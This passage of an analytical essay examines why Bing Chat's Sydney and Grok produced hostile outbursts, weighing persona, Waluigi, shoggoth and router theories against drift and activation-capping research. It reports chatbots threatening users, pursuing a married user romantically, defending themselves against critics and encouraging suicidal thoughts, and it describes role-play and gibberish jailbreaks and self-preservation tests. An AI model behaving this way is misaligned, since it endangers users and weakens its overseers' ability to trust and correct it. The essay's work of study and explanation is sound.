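In the calculation with three characters, a helpful assistant that snaps once in a hundred lines still had a 52 per cent share after a hostile line. If it snapped only once in a million lines, the same line would cut its share to about 0.01 per cent. This gives some support to the first half of the argument, that the better behaved a character is, the more a single hostile line suggests somebody else is speaking. The second half requires a villain who is just as polite as the hero until the moment of betrayal. An ordinary troll would tend to show its hostility earlier, so each polite line slightly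 lowers its share.

As evidence, Nardo says that Bing Chat was seen turning rude but never turning polite again. In the wider record, however, the ordinary Bing did come back, at least briefly when Roose asked about buying a rake and often after Thompson's web searches. Nardo also relied on conversations that people had shared because they went wrong. Bing Chat had helped inspire the idea, so it could not be an independent test of it. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* records a Twitter user applying the phrase to a discussion of Bing Chat on 20 February 2023, less than two weeks before Nardo's post.

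Jailbreaks are the other common example. In these, a user persuades a chatbot to ignore its rules, often by having it play an unrestricted alter ego such as ChatGPT's "DAN". Jailbreaks show that a chatbot can play the opposite character, but Nardo's claim is that training made that character easier to elicit. Testing this would mean comparing how much prompting the character needs before and after the training. For simple, common traits such as rudeness, the result may well contradict Nardo, because a base model will write a rude character with hardly any prompting. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a later post, makes an exception for this reason. It says that if a trait is simple and the training text already contains both it and its opposite, training for the trait should not make the opposite easier to elicit.

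Nardo also suggests that RLHF may have made Bing Chat worse by favouring villainous characters who behave well while people are rating them. That can't be the explanation if Microsoft didn't use RLHF.

The Waluigi effect did not predict Grok's behavior, because whether the behavior fits the theory depends on which property counts as the desirable one. If it is the usual one of being polite and unprejudiced, then MechaHitler is its opposite and an example of the effect. But xAI's prompt told Grok to be politically incorrect, and the opposite of that would be a chatbot that lectures people about offensive language. On this reading, Grok took the instruction too far instead of reversing it.

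### Objections to the character view

More generally, the character view explains very little, because it can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact. The training text contains so many kinds of speaker that some character will match nearly anything a chatbot writes. A proponent can say that Gemini was playing a troll when it wrote "Please die", and could have said it was playing a poet if it had written a love poem instead.

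Supporters can answer that the view makes predictions besides the one about regenerated replies. If the view is right, writing about AI should affect later AI, as it did in the Tice experiment, and an unusual aim that belongs to no stock character should not keep appearing in many different roles. But these predictions are mostly about trends and averages, so the objection still applies to a single exchange from February 2023 that nobody can rerun.

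Another difficulty for this view is that chatbots make mistakes unlike those of any human character. Chatbots that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered "No", then apologised and said yes.

Marks and colleagues reply with the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but in either case the author is still writing a character. The line would count against the persona selection model only if it served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. They attribute the arithmetic slips to the author's limits. They explain jailbreaks that use strings of gibberish in a similar way, as something like getting the author drunk.

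This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because text unlike any human's can be explained away as bad writing while human-like text still counts as support.

In the *Avatar* exchange, Bing treated December 2022 as later than February 2023. People seldom make that mistake, so it was probably a failure of the model. Bing then defended the mistake and blamed the user's phone, as a stubborn person might, so on this account the model was writing a character who could not admit the error.

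A letter in The Hedgehog Review (2025) mostly accepts the text-prediction account but finds it hard to reconcile with how quickly Sydney fell in love. In a single conversation, the chatbot went from small talk to wanting Roose to leave his wife. That speed may not be so strange for fiction, since the transcript is roughly the length of a short story and characters in short stories fall in love quickly. It would be much less likely in a real conversation between strangers.

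The most serious objection is that post-training may do more than choose and polish a character. Colin Fraser, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, agrees that Claude is a character in a transcript that the user and the model write together. But he describes the model as choosing words at random, with odds that developers have adjusted to please the people who rate its answers. On this account, post-training gives the model a tendency to please raters that a model trained only to predict text would lack.

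Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is flipping a coin. Heads means the assistant gets a probability question, and tails means it has to write code for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model completed it with heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across many variants, it more often chose the side that led to its preferred task, while the base model it was trained from typically chose each side about 50 per cent of the time.

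The coin is in the user's part of the script, so the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Similarly, when given a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject every time, even though nothing in the text marks it as a conversation with an assistant. A model that only predicted text would show neither behavior. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the model's other characters, which would be mostly consistent with the character view. They also accept that the model itself may have acquired preferences. They describe a range of possibilities, from an alien "shoggoth" that wears the Assistant as a mask to a neutral "operating system" that merely runs it, and do not claim to know which is right.

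This objection matters less for Bing Chat, if its post-training was light, than for Grok, about whose training xAI has disclosed little, and it matters most for later systems. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will give a model more opportunities to develop aims that belong to none of its characters. Developers increased post-training considerably during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their account predicted assistants' behaviour as well as before.

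## The view that the outbursts show the model's own goals

Some readers of the Bing Chat transcripts thought the chatbot had revealed something about itself. People who say this can mean different things. They may mean that the model has a fixed hidden goal, which its polite manner usually conceals, or that training left it with drives, such as protecting itself or winning arguments, that appear when it is provoked. Or they may mean only that developers can't control what a model learns, which could be true even of a model with no goals. Commentators often mistake evidence of poor control for evidence of a hidden goal.

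### A hidden goal behind a mask

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, came close to claiming that the model had a hidden goal in TIME's February 2023 article *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. He called language models "alien" and compared RLHF to putting a smiley-face mask on them. He said the mask stays on if nobody pushes too hard, but an unexpected prompt exposes a "massive underbelly of insanity". He spoke of an alien "with inscrutable motives" but did not say what the motives might be, and he thought it made little sense to call such a system good or evil.

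Marks and colleagues call a strong version of this idea the shoggoth view, after a tentacled monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the model has its own goals, though not necessarily a humanlike psychology, and it plays the Assistant only to serve those goals. It could use the character for its own purposes, as an actor might have Hamlet argue for higher pay, and in a sufficiently unusual situation it could stop playing the character altogether.

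The possibility is not far-fetched. Marks and colleagues point out that neural networks that started from random numbers have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without human games to copy. Such a network's pursuit of a win can't be an imitation of a human player. A chatbot that gets enough reinforcement learning might likewise acquire an aim that belongs to none of its characters. If that aim produced answers that raters liked, training would not remove it.

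Bing Chat is a poor candidate, though, because Microsoft may have given it little or no reinforcement learning. The transcripts also fit the theory poorly. Bing Chat wrote that it wanted freedom, an apology and a married columnist's love, which are very human desires that an alien would have no obvious reason to share. If Leahy was right about what lies under the mask, Sydney was probably a second mask, and its confession to Roose is no guide to what the alien wants.

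In a passage quoted in *Large language models as actors* (2025), Colin Fraser concludes that a model can depict a character pursuing a goal without itself pursuing that goal. When he played tic-tac-toe against Claude, it played strangely for somebody trying to win, although its text portrayed a player who had considered every angle. He admits that the case is confusing, because the game existed in the real world as well as in the story. Bing Chat's threats are confusing in the same way, because von Hagen was a real person whom it had looked up on the web.

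### Drives that training left in place

We can attribute a drive to Bing Chat without knowing its ultimate aim if the same reaction recurs with different users, and there is some evidence that it did. In November 2022, when Deepa Gupta suggested sharing screenshots of their exchange, the chatbot called this a "futile and desperate attempt", according to Fortune (2023). TIME quoted it telling von Hagen the following February that it did not want to harm him, "but I also do not want to be harmed by you". Gupta had threatened to expose the chatbot and von Hagen had already done so, and it responded to both as if it were defending itself.

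In the discussion of Hubinger's collection of screenshots, one commenter argued that users were poking Bing Chat, not programming it to be hostile. The commenter said the same messages would not have drawn similar replies from ChatGPT or Claude, which at the time rarely turned malicious unless somebody asked them to play a villain. Another commenter reported that Bing Chat had become defensive over an innocent question about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). If these reports are right, much of the hostility came from the model or its hidden instructions, since users did not ask for it.

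That is decent evidence of a stable trait, but the trait could belong to a character, since a touchy character will defend itself against critics in every scene. Gwern suggested that Sydney's character might have come from users' conversations with Microsoft's earlier chatbots. People love bickering with chatbots, and Microsoft had probably collected huge amounts of small talk over the years it had run them.

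One experiment seemed to support the idea that larger models have a drive to protect themselves. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in December 2022, Perez, Hubinger and others at Anthropic had language models write many test questions, then put them to models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. The smaller base models gave self-preserving answers about 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Base models with 22 billion and 52 billion parameters did so about 60 per cent of the time. Gwern thought this might explain why Sydney retaliated so fiercely, since GPT-4 was the most capable model the public had yet used.

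The result gives that view little support. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is small, and the models only answered questions about self-preservation without acting to preserve themselves. As another commenter pointed out, they were also answering as an Assistant character, so the wish might have belonged to the character rather than to the model.

The study's results on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, do not match Sydney's behaviour well. The largest base model repeated the user's opinion about 75 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Bing Chat told a polite user that he was wrong about what year it was. Gwern replied that Sydney was usually cooperative until an argument started. But when someone tried to reproduce the sycophancy result on OpenAI's models, none of the base models showed it, so the result may have been specific to Anthropic's.

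### The hypothesis about larger models

When Hubinger called Bing Chat misaligned, he meant only that it behaved in ways that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, because many of the failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. He offered what he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat might run on a larger base model than ChatGPT, and that failures in which a chatbot seems to act on its own aims might be harder to remove from larger models. He cited the 2022 study as some evidence.

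He was right that Bing Chat ran on a newer and more capable model. But Bing Chat and ChatGPT also differed in their post-training, so comparing them could not show which difference mattered. A better comparison came in March 2023, when OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT after extensive RLHF. No similar wave of threats and declarations of love followed. If the two products used much the same base model, the behaviour could be suppressed in a model of that size.

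This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because OpenAI could have spent months of extra work removing what was "harder to remove." Training could also have suppressed the hostile text without removing whatever produced it. A proper test would apply identical post-training to base models of several sizes and count the remaining hostile replies. Hubinger himself thought many explanations were plausible, including that the developers had trained Bing Chat for the wrong personality.

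### Poor control without a hidden goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, commented on Bing Chat while the first screenshots were spreading. In a tweet of 15 February 2023, reprinted in the newsletter Everyday AI, he recalled people assuring him that sensible developers would never connect an AI to the internet once it showed signs of agency. Instead, he wrote, the developers had thought it "would make a great search engine".

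The two men's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rests partly on the claim that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. *Grown, Not Crafted*, the book's online supplement on this subject, stresses that AIs are code running on computers but violate many assumptions people make about handcrafted software. An engineer can look for the line that prints an insult in an ordinary program, but a language model has none, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the text comes out roughly right. Leahy had made the same point about Sydney in 2023, telling TIME that its behaviour "was not coded".

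Soares applies the idea to current systems. In The Irish Times' *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI* (2025), he cites early signs of "AI steering in directions nobody wanted", and Yudkowsky compares Grok and its rivals to "small, cute hatchling dragons". In Milmo (2025), *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, Soares says the death of a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT for months is another sign that developers can't properly control these systems. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) opens an interview with Soares with a question about the "alien drives" that emerge from training.

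The evidence from Bing Chat and Grok doesn't support the word "steering". When a chatbot produces text that its developer didn't want, the developer has failed to control it, but the model may not have been pursuing a goal. A program that mistranslates a menu also produces text nobody wanted. To show that a model has unwanted aims, Soares needs evidence that it keeps working towards the same result when circumstances change.

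The control claim itself has good support. xAI had to run experiments to find which instructions had caused Grok's outbursts, and none of the instructions it found mentioned Hitler. Kevin Scott of Microsoft told Roose that conversations like his revealed things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). Scott somewhat overstated the difficulty, since Gupta had already encountered a hostile Sydney during testing.

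People can also accept this claim without believing in anything alien. Tufekci (2025), in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, calls language models "plausibility engines" and denies that they have humanlike intelligence. She compares Grok with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages soon after its release in 2016. She writes that companies can nudge such systems with instructions but can't direct them. She and Leahy have very different ideas of what a language model is, but both think its developers don't really control it.

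The claim now has supporters inside the leading companies. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called modern AI "grown more than designed" and warned that nobody can assume it follows human principles by default, as Fortune (2026) reported. He was writing about the risks of increasingly capable systems, not explaining Sydney or MechaHitler.

Leahy called Sydney "a warning shot". Gwern later objected that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation, because by definition nothing terrible has happened yet. Anyone who considers the episode a minor bug can point to the patch. The patches to Sydney and Grok had some effect, so the companies had some control, though it was poor.

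### Engines, stories and routers

Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities between a shoggoth, an alien with its own plans, and a program that merely completes text. The operating system view is at the opposite end from the shoggoth. It treats the model as a neutral engine that runs characters, so any goal belongs to a character rather than the engine, as in janus's comparison of the model to the laws of physics. On this view, post-training may add simple devices such as a content filter, but these don't amount to a new agent.

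The model may also simulate a whole story, not just a character. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord without planning to at the start. An assistant in a similar story could be sincerely helpful at first and turn bad later because that is how the plot develops. Examining its intentions early in the conversation would then reveal nothing wrong.

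The router view adds a simple mechanism that selects which character the model plays. This mechanism might be just pattern-matching, much less intelligent than the characters, but it can still push conversations towards a result that no character intends.

Marks and colleagues don't apply these ideas to Bing Chat or Grok, but the views lead to different expectations about them.

| View | What one would expect of Bing Chat | What one would expect of Grok |
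|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | One aim behind the quarrels, threats and declarations of love, which persists when the subject changes | The same aim on X and in the private tab, perhaps better hidden in one of them |
| Router | A change of character whenever a trigger learned in training appears | Different characters in different threads, all of which tend to produce the same result, such as more replies |
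| Operating system | Hostility that depends on the context and stops when the context changes enough | Hostility that depends on the thread and the instructions, with ordinary replies elsewhere |
| Story with its own plot | A dark turn at a dramatically suitable moment, even if the user resists it | Not much, because most exchanges are too short to develop a plot |

The operating system view fits both cases fairly well. Grok's private tab behaved normally, and a web search often turned Sydney back into Bing. The story view better explains why Sydney kept declaring its love when Roose wanted to discuss programming languages, because an unwilling partner is a normal part of a love story. It explains little about the case of von Hagen, who received a threat in the first reply.

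If defenders of the shoggoth view explain Grok's normal private replies by saying that the alien was hiding, the view would fit almost any behaviour and would no longer predict anything about Grok. Marks and colleagues think deep learning tends to reuse what a model already has, as evolution reused the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. A base model can already play characters who pursue goals, so adapting one of them should be easier than growing a separate agent from scratch.

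They don't consider the matter settled. The coin flip result suggests that post-training leaves something new in a model. They also cite a 2025 study by Minder and others in which under 1 per cent of the model's internal features were specific to the post-trained version. In such studies, the new features often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. It is unclear whether these features extend the Assistant or belong to something else.

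### How a router could produce an obsessive admirer

Marks and colleagues show how a router could acquire something like a goal, using the example of a chatbot trained to keep users engaged.

The model can play a librarian, a cheerful friend or an obsessive admirer. The router keeps the current character until the user sends a bored reply, then switches to one of the other two at random. In this hypothetical example, users send a bored reply to the librarian half the time, to the friend 30 per cent of the time, and to the admirer only 10 per cent of the time, because they are flattered by the admirer or argue with it.

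| Character | What the character wants | Chance of a bored reply | Average stay | Share of a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | To answer the question | 50% | 2 replies | 13% |
| Cheerful friend | To have a pleasant chat | 30% | 3.3 replies | 22% |
| Obsessive admirer | To win the user's love | 10% | 10 replies | 65% |

A character's average stay is 1 divided by the chance of a bored reply. Over a long conversation, the router picks each character equally often, so each character's share of the replies depends only on its average stay. The average stays add up to 15.3 replies, and the admirer's is 10, so the admirer gives 65 per cent of the replies.

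The system behaves as though it were trying to keep the user talking, even though none of its characters wants to maximise engagement. The admirer wants love, and the router only checks for boredom, without any concept of love or engagement. Asking the admirer about its motives would not reveal the system's apparent goal, because the admirer could honestly deny any interest in the company's usage figures.

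Marks and colleagues give a similar example of deception, in which a company trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a liar, but it might also switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who misleads the user without lying.

A router like the one with the admirer could explain part of Roose's conversation. His objections to the declarations of love were short and calm, but they responded to what the chatbot had written, so a crude check for boredom might have counted them as interest. His attempts to change the subject are harder to explain, because they should have triggered a switch to another character. Bing Chat also told him that it wanted to end the conversation, which fits poorly with trying to keep him engaged. And it threatened von Hagen before it could have observed whether he was bored. Microsoft asked for "engaging"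 answers in the system prompt, but there is no evidence that it trained the model on how long users stayed.

xAI's explanation of Grok sounds more like a router. According to the company's apology, printed by Engadget, the old instructions led Grok to give "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user". These were instructions in the context, though, and not a mechanism that training had built into the model. If Grok had also learned such a mechanism, it should have contradicted hateful posts in threads where contradiction drew more replies than agreement. A model that merely copied the tone would have agreed with them anyway. xAI has not said whether it ran any test that would distinguish the two.

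### Replies to the claim that the model has goals

In both cases the hostility followed the subjects that users raised, and each model's apparent aims changed with the subject. Grok also did not keep a steady identity. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a reply from the same period in which Grok answered a question about Musk in the first person, as though Musk were writing. A model with one lasting aim could play different parts to achieve it, but nobody has identified an aim that Sydney's jealousy and Grok's praise of Hitler would both serve, though models from different companies needn't have shared one.

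A later case involving Microsoft's Copilot was an unusually clear example of a user supplying the aim. Understanding AI recounts that in February 2024 a Reddit user told Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the legal requirement to worship it. Both were made up. Copilot typically accepted the name and the requirement, declared itself the user's master and threatened disobedient users with torture. Its desire for worship came from the user's message. The model added the threats itself, but a reader would expect them from a character called SupremacyAGI.

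Neither company is known to have trained its chatbot to protect itself or to admire Hitler. This is a good reply to the claim that a developer planted such a goal, but a weaker reply to Soares, who worries that training produces aims nobody chose. The point is also less certain for Grok than for Bing Chat because, as Tufekci points out, Musk had asked X users for "divisive facts" and said they were for training Grok. Training on such material could have made the posts more likely without giving Grok any goal.

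Sydney's stated wishes also resemble those of machines in fiction, as Claude's supposed plan to make paperclips did, so they are poor evidence of a real aim, though they don't rule one out. In the discussion of Hubinger's screenshots, one participant argued that when a model writes that it is thinking about ways to kill someone, we can't infer from this whether it is planning to do so. Others thought this too confident. One said he would bet against any real intent behind Bing Chat's threats, but knew of no principled way to tell an empty sentence from one that reflected planning. Another asked what a model with free access to the web would do after writing that it wanted to kill somebody.

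Someone in the same discussion tried a crude test by telling Bing Chat that seeing a certain actor's name would put their life in danger, then provoking it by bringing up ways to hack its instructions. In about five conversations, the chatbot often got annoyed and ended the exchange, but it never wrote the name, which would have been an easy way to act on its hostility. Five attempts are too few to show that it never would have, and it may not have connected the warning with the quarrel.

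## Whether conversation alone moves a model off its usual character

Microsoft blamed long sessions for much of Bing Chat's strange behaviour. Outsiders could not test this on Bing Chat, but researchers have since run long conversations with other models and measured how far each moved from its usual manner. Some conversations move a model away from the Assistant persona even when nobody instructs it to play a role, and the subject seems to matter more than the length.

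### Losing hold of the instructions

An early experiment, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction. For example, one might have to answer in French and the other to be joyful. To check the French-speaking copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a test question about visiting London, and software estimated how likely the new answer was to be in French. They wrote 100 instructions with tests like this and averaged the results over 200 conversations.

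When two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an openly available model from Meta, talked to each other with different instructions, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction. It also began to follow the other copy's, which it could only infer from that copy's messages. This resembles Microsoft's claim that Bing Chat sometimes reflected its users' tone.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so a growing conversation can take weight away from the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 600-token prompt would get 60 per cent of the weight in a 1,000-token context and 6 per cent in a 10,000-token one. In a smaller LLaMA model, the prompt's share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. This shows only that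 the model's attention to the prompt and its obedience to it fell together. Strengthening that attention did help the model follow the instruction, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still presents the attention explanation as a hypothesis.

The fading influence of its instructions could explain why Bing Chat stopped being "positive" and "entertaining", but not why it became hostile or professed love. It also can't explain the threat to von Hagen, because the threat came in a first reply that repeated much of the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2024 study in which models that lost track of a user's instructions returned to their default manner. In a chatbot with thorough post-training, that default should be the Assistant, so to explain Sydney we need to know whether the default itself can drift.

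### How to measure distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All three have public weights, so the researchers could record the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

They first drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and a bitter one would answer differently. They used another model to check whether each answer expressed the role, and discarded those that did not. They then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get one long list of numbers for each role, and did the same for its ordinary answers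 as the Assistant.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the fully played roles

The researchers calculated each new reply's projection, which measures how far the reply's activations extend along the axis. A high projection means the model is internally close to its usual Assistant state.

Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, so the Assistant Axis might have been unimportant to the models. To check, Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, characters such as the bard and the ghost were at one end and characters such as the reviewer and the consultant were at the other, with the ordinary Assistant almost at the consultant's end. This direction was close to the Assistant Axis, so these models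 seem to distinguish characters mainly by how Assistant-like they are.

Changing the activations also changed the character. Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model, when it was given the role of a debugger and asked its name. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience as a software developer. Pushing Llama and Gemma much further produced mystical, theatrical prose.

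The axis seems to have begun forming before post-training. When Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the finished version's role-playing answers, the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical to those in the finished version. They also added the finished models' axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing towards the Assistant produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose.

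This supports the view that post-training builds the Assistant largely from helpful human characters in the training text. The evidence is less direct than Anthropic's summary of the work makes it sound. The summary reports very similar axes in the base and finished models, but for Gemma, the comparison used text that the finished model wrote. It therefore shows that the base model can represent the difference between these characters, but not that it would produce the same characters itself.

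### The conversations that caused drift

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and philosophical questions about AI. For each subject, they invented five users with 20 topics each, for 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under study had no system prompt, so nothing told it to leave the Assistant persona. Another company's model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in that role, in case one of them steered conversations in an unusual way.

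Coding conversations kept all three models close to the Assistant, and writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three much further from it, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most when the subject was an AI's inner life.

The researchers then grouped the users' messages to see which kinds came before the least Assistant-like replies. Several of those kinds resemble what Roose typed to Bing Chat.

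| Kind of message | Example from the experiment | Closest match in Roose's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on itself | "You're still hedging" | Questions about its rules and its shadow self |
| Demanding an account of inner experience | "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out" | Questions about its feelings and stress |
| Asking for a particular voice | A request for rougher, more ironic prose | His request to imagine its darkest wishes |
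| Revealing emotional vulnerability | A user whose hands shook in a pottery class | Weak: he wrote that he trusted and liked the chatbot |

Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or practical advice kept the models near the Assistant persona. Roose made a similar request when he asked for help buying a rake, which briefly brought back the ordinary Bing.

The von Hagen case also fits fairly well, because he asked for the chatbot's honest opinion and for a choice between its rules and his safety. The *Avatar* quarrel doesn't fit, because it involved a practical question about where a film was showing. Lu and colleagues didn't test disputes over facts, so their experiment doesn't show whether contradicting a chatbot would be enough to move it off its usual character.

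### The latest message or the whole conversation

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model drifts a little further with each emotional message. They converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used these to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply and, separately, how far it had moved since its previous reply.

The latest message predicted the model's position well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) between 0.53 and 0.77. But it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of about 0.10.

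A short conversation with invented positions shows why this counts against slow build-up. If only the latest message matters, a practical question puts the model at 4 and an emotional one puts it at 1. If effects accumulate, each emotional message moves the model down by 3, and a practical question leaves it where it was.

| User's message | Position if only the latest message matters | Change | Position if effects accumulate | Change |
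|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 4 | | 4 | |
| Practical | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Emotional | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Emotional | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Practical | 4 | +3 | −2 | 0 |

If only the latest message matters, the kind of message determines the model's position, but an emotional message can change that position by −3 or 0. If effects accumulate, an emotional message always changes the position by −3, but the resulting position could be 1 or −2. The measured results look much more like the first case.

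Yet the average conversation about feelings did drift further over time. These findings are compatible if the users' messages became more intense as the conversation went on. A warm or mysterious reply can lead the user to write something more personal, which then moves the model further. The drift would come from this exchange, without anything accumulating inside the model. Roose's conversation could have worked this way too, since he chose his questions after reading the chatbot's answers.

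However, the earlier conversation may still matter. The analysis's R² of 0.53 to 0.77 leaves 23 to 47 per cent of the variation unexplained, and some of that could come from earlier turns. The latest message also partly reflects those turns, because the user wrote it in response to them. A better test would put the same message after several different conversations and compare the replies.

In one of the study's example conversations, the opening message instructed Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its first replies were far from the Assistant, but ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the Assistant. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but when the user later asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Similarly, a web search often brought back the ordinary Bing. The example fits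 less well with Roose's failure to stop the declarations of love by changing the subject, although one of his new subjects, favourite films, still invited the chatbot to express personal tastes.

### Distance from the Assistant is not malice

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model far from the Assistant is more likely to give harmful answers. In the first turn, they gave Qwen one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 first turns with every harmful question, for a total of 1.21 million combinations.

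The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often a harmful answer followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation. The character also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A large distance means the model has left a character that reliably refuses, but its new character may be kind, cruel or merely poetic.

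These harmful answers, which help a criminal who asks for help, also differ from the behavior that made Bing Chat notorious, such as threatening a user who had asked for its opinion. The experiment did not measure unprompted threats or insults. Even if someone had found Sydney far from the Assistant, that distance alone would not have shown whether it was about to write a love letter or a threat.

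### Holding the model in place

If drift contributes to harmful replies, preventing it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which adjusts a model's activations whenever they fall too far from the Assistant. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed.

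Suppose a model had only two activations, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. If h = (2, 5), its projection is 2, which is 1 below τ, so the rule adds 1 along the axis, giving (3, 5). If h = (4, 5), the projection is above τ and nothing changes. In both cases the second number, which might represent the topic or the grammar, stays the same.

The researchers applied the rule to several neighbouring layers at once in Qwen and Llama. They set the limit at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded, which is about where the ordinary Assistant lies.

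They then tried 1,100 attacks that instruct a model to play a character willing to do harm. Without capping, such attacks had worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, or by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary. At a 60 per cent reduction, an attack that had worked 80 times in 100 would still work about 32 times. The models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, emotional intelligence and following instructions. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same attacks and tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

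When the researchers changed the activations, the answers changed too, which is better evidence than a correlation. But the attacks explicitly ask for a harmful character, while Roose, at least by the end, was asking for the opposite. The evidence on ordinary conversation comes from a few examples that the researchers replayed with the same user messages.

In one of them, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. Llama told the user "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", gradually became their romantic companion, and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. With capping, it suggested that the user also seek connection with other people, and it treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. This is the study's closest parallel to Sydney's declarations of love, though here the user wanted the attachment.

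### Where long conversations settle

Other experiments have two models talk to each other without a human. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which paired copies of Claude Opus 4 repeatedly moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every message were 10 per cent warmer than the one before, the twentieth would be about six times as warm as the first.

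Ko and Geiping looked for such end states, which they call attractors, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Each debate paired two copies of the same model or two different models, and usually one side supported a statement while the other opposed it. A separate program converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style. The researchers then subtracted the average for the reply's topic so that they could compare where debates about different topics ended.

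When each model debated a copy of itself, its final replies varied but tended to be more like one another than like those of the nearest other model. This was also true when neither copy had a side to argue and when the researchers repeated selected debates. The models also had recognisable habits. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1, which is newer than the model behind the July 2025 posts, was the most negative and the least inclined to agree.

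When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself, but some models moved more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have after debating its own copy, and 1 means it ended where its partner would have after debating the partner's own copy, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. A model can therefore shift its partner towards its own habits while changing little itself.

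Something similar might explain why Bing Chat kept returning to love when Roose tried to talk about other things. But an attractor has to recur, and a single conversation can't show that. The Associated Press's long conversation ended in insults, so if Bing Chat had attractors, it probably had more than one. When Ko and Geiping had copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned sides, the copies' opinions settled at a level typical of that model rather than simply becoming more extreme.

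### Closed models and real users

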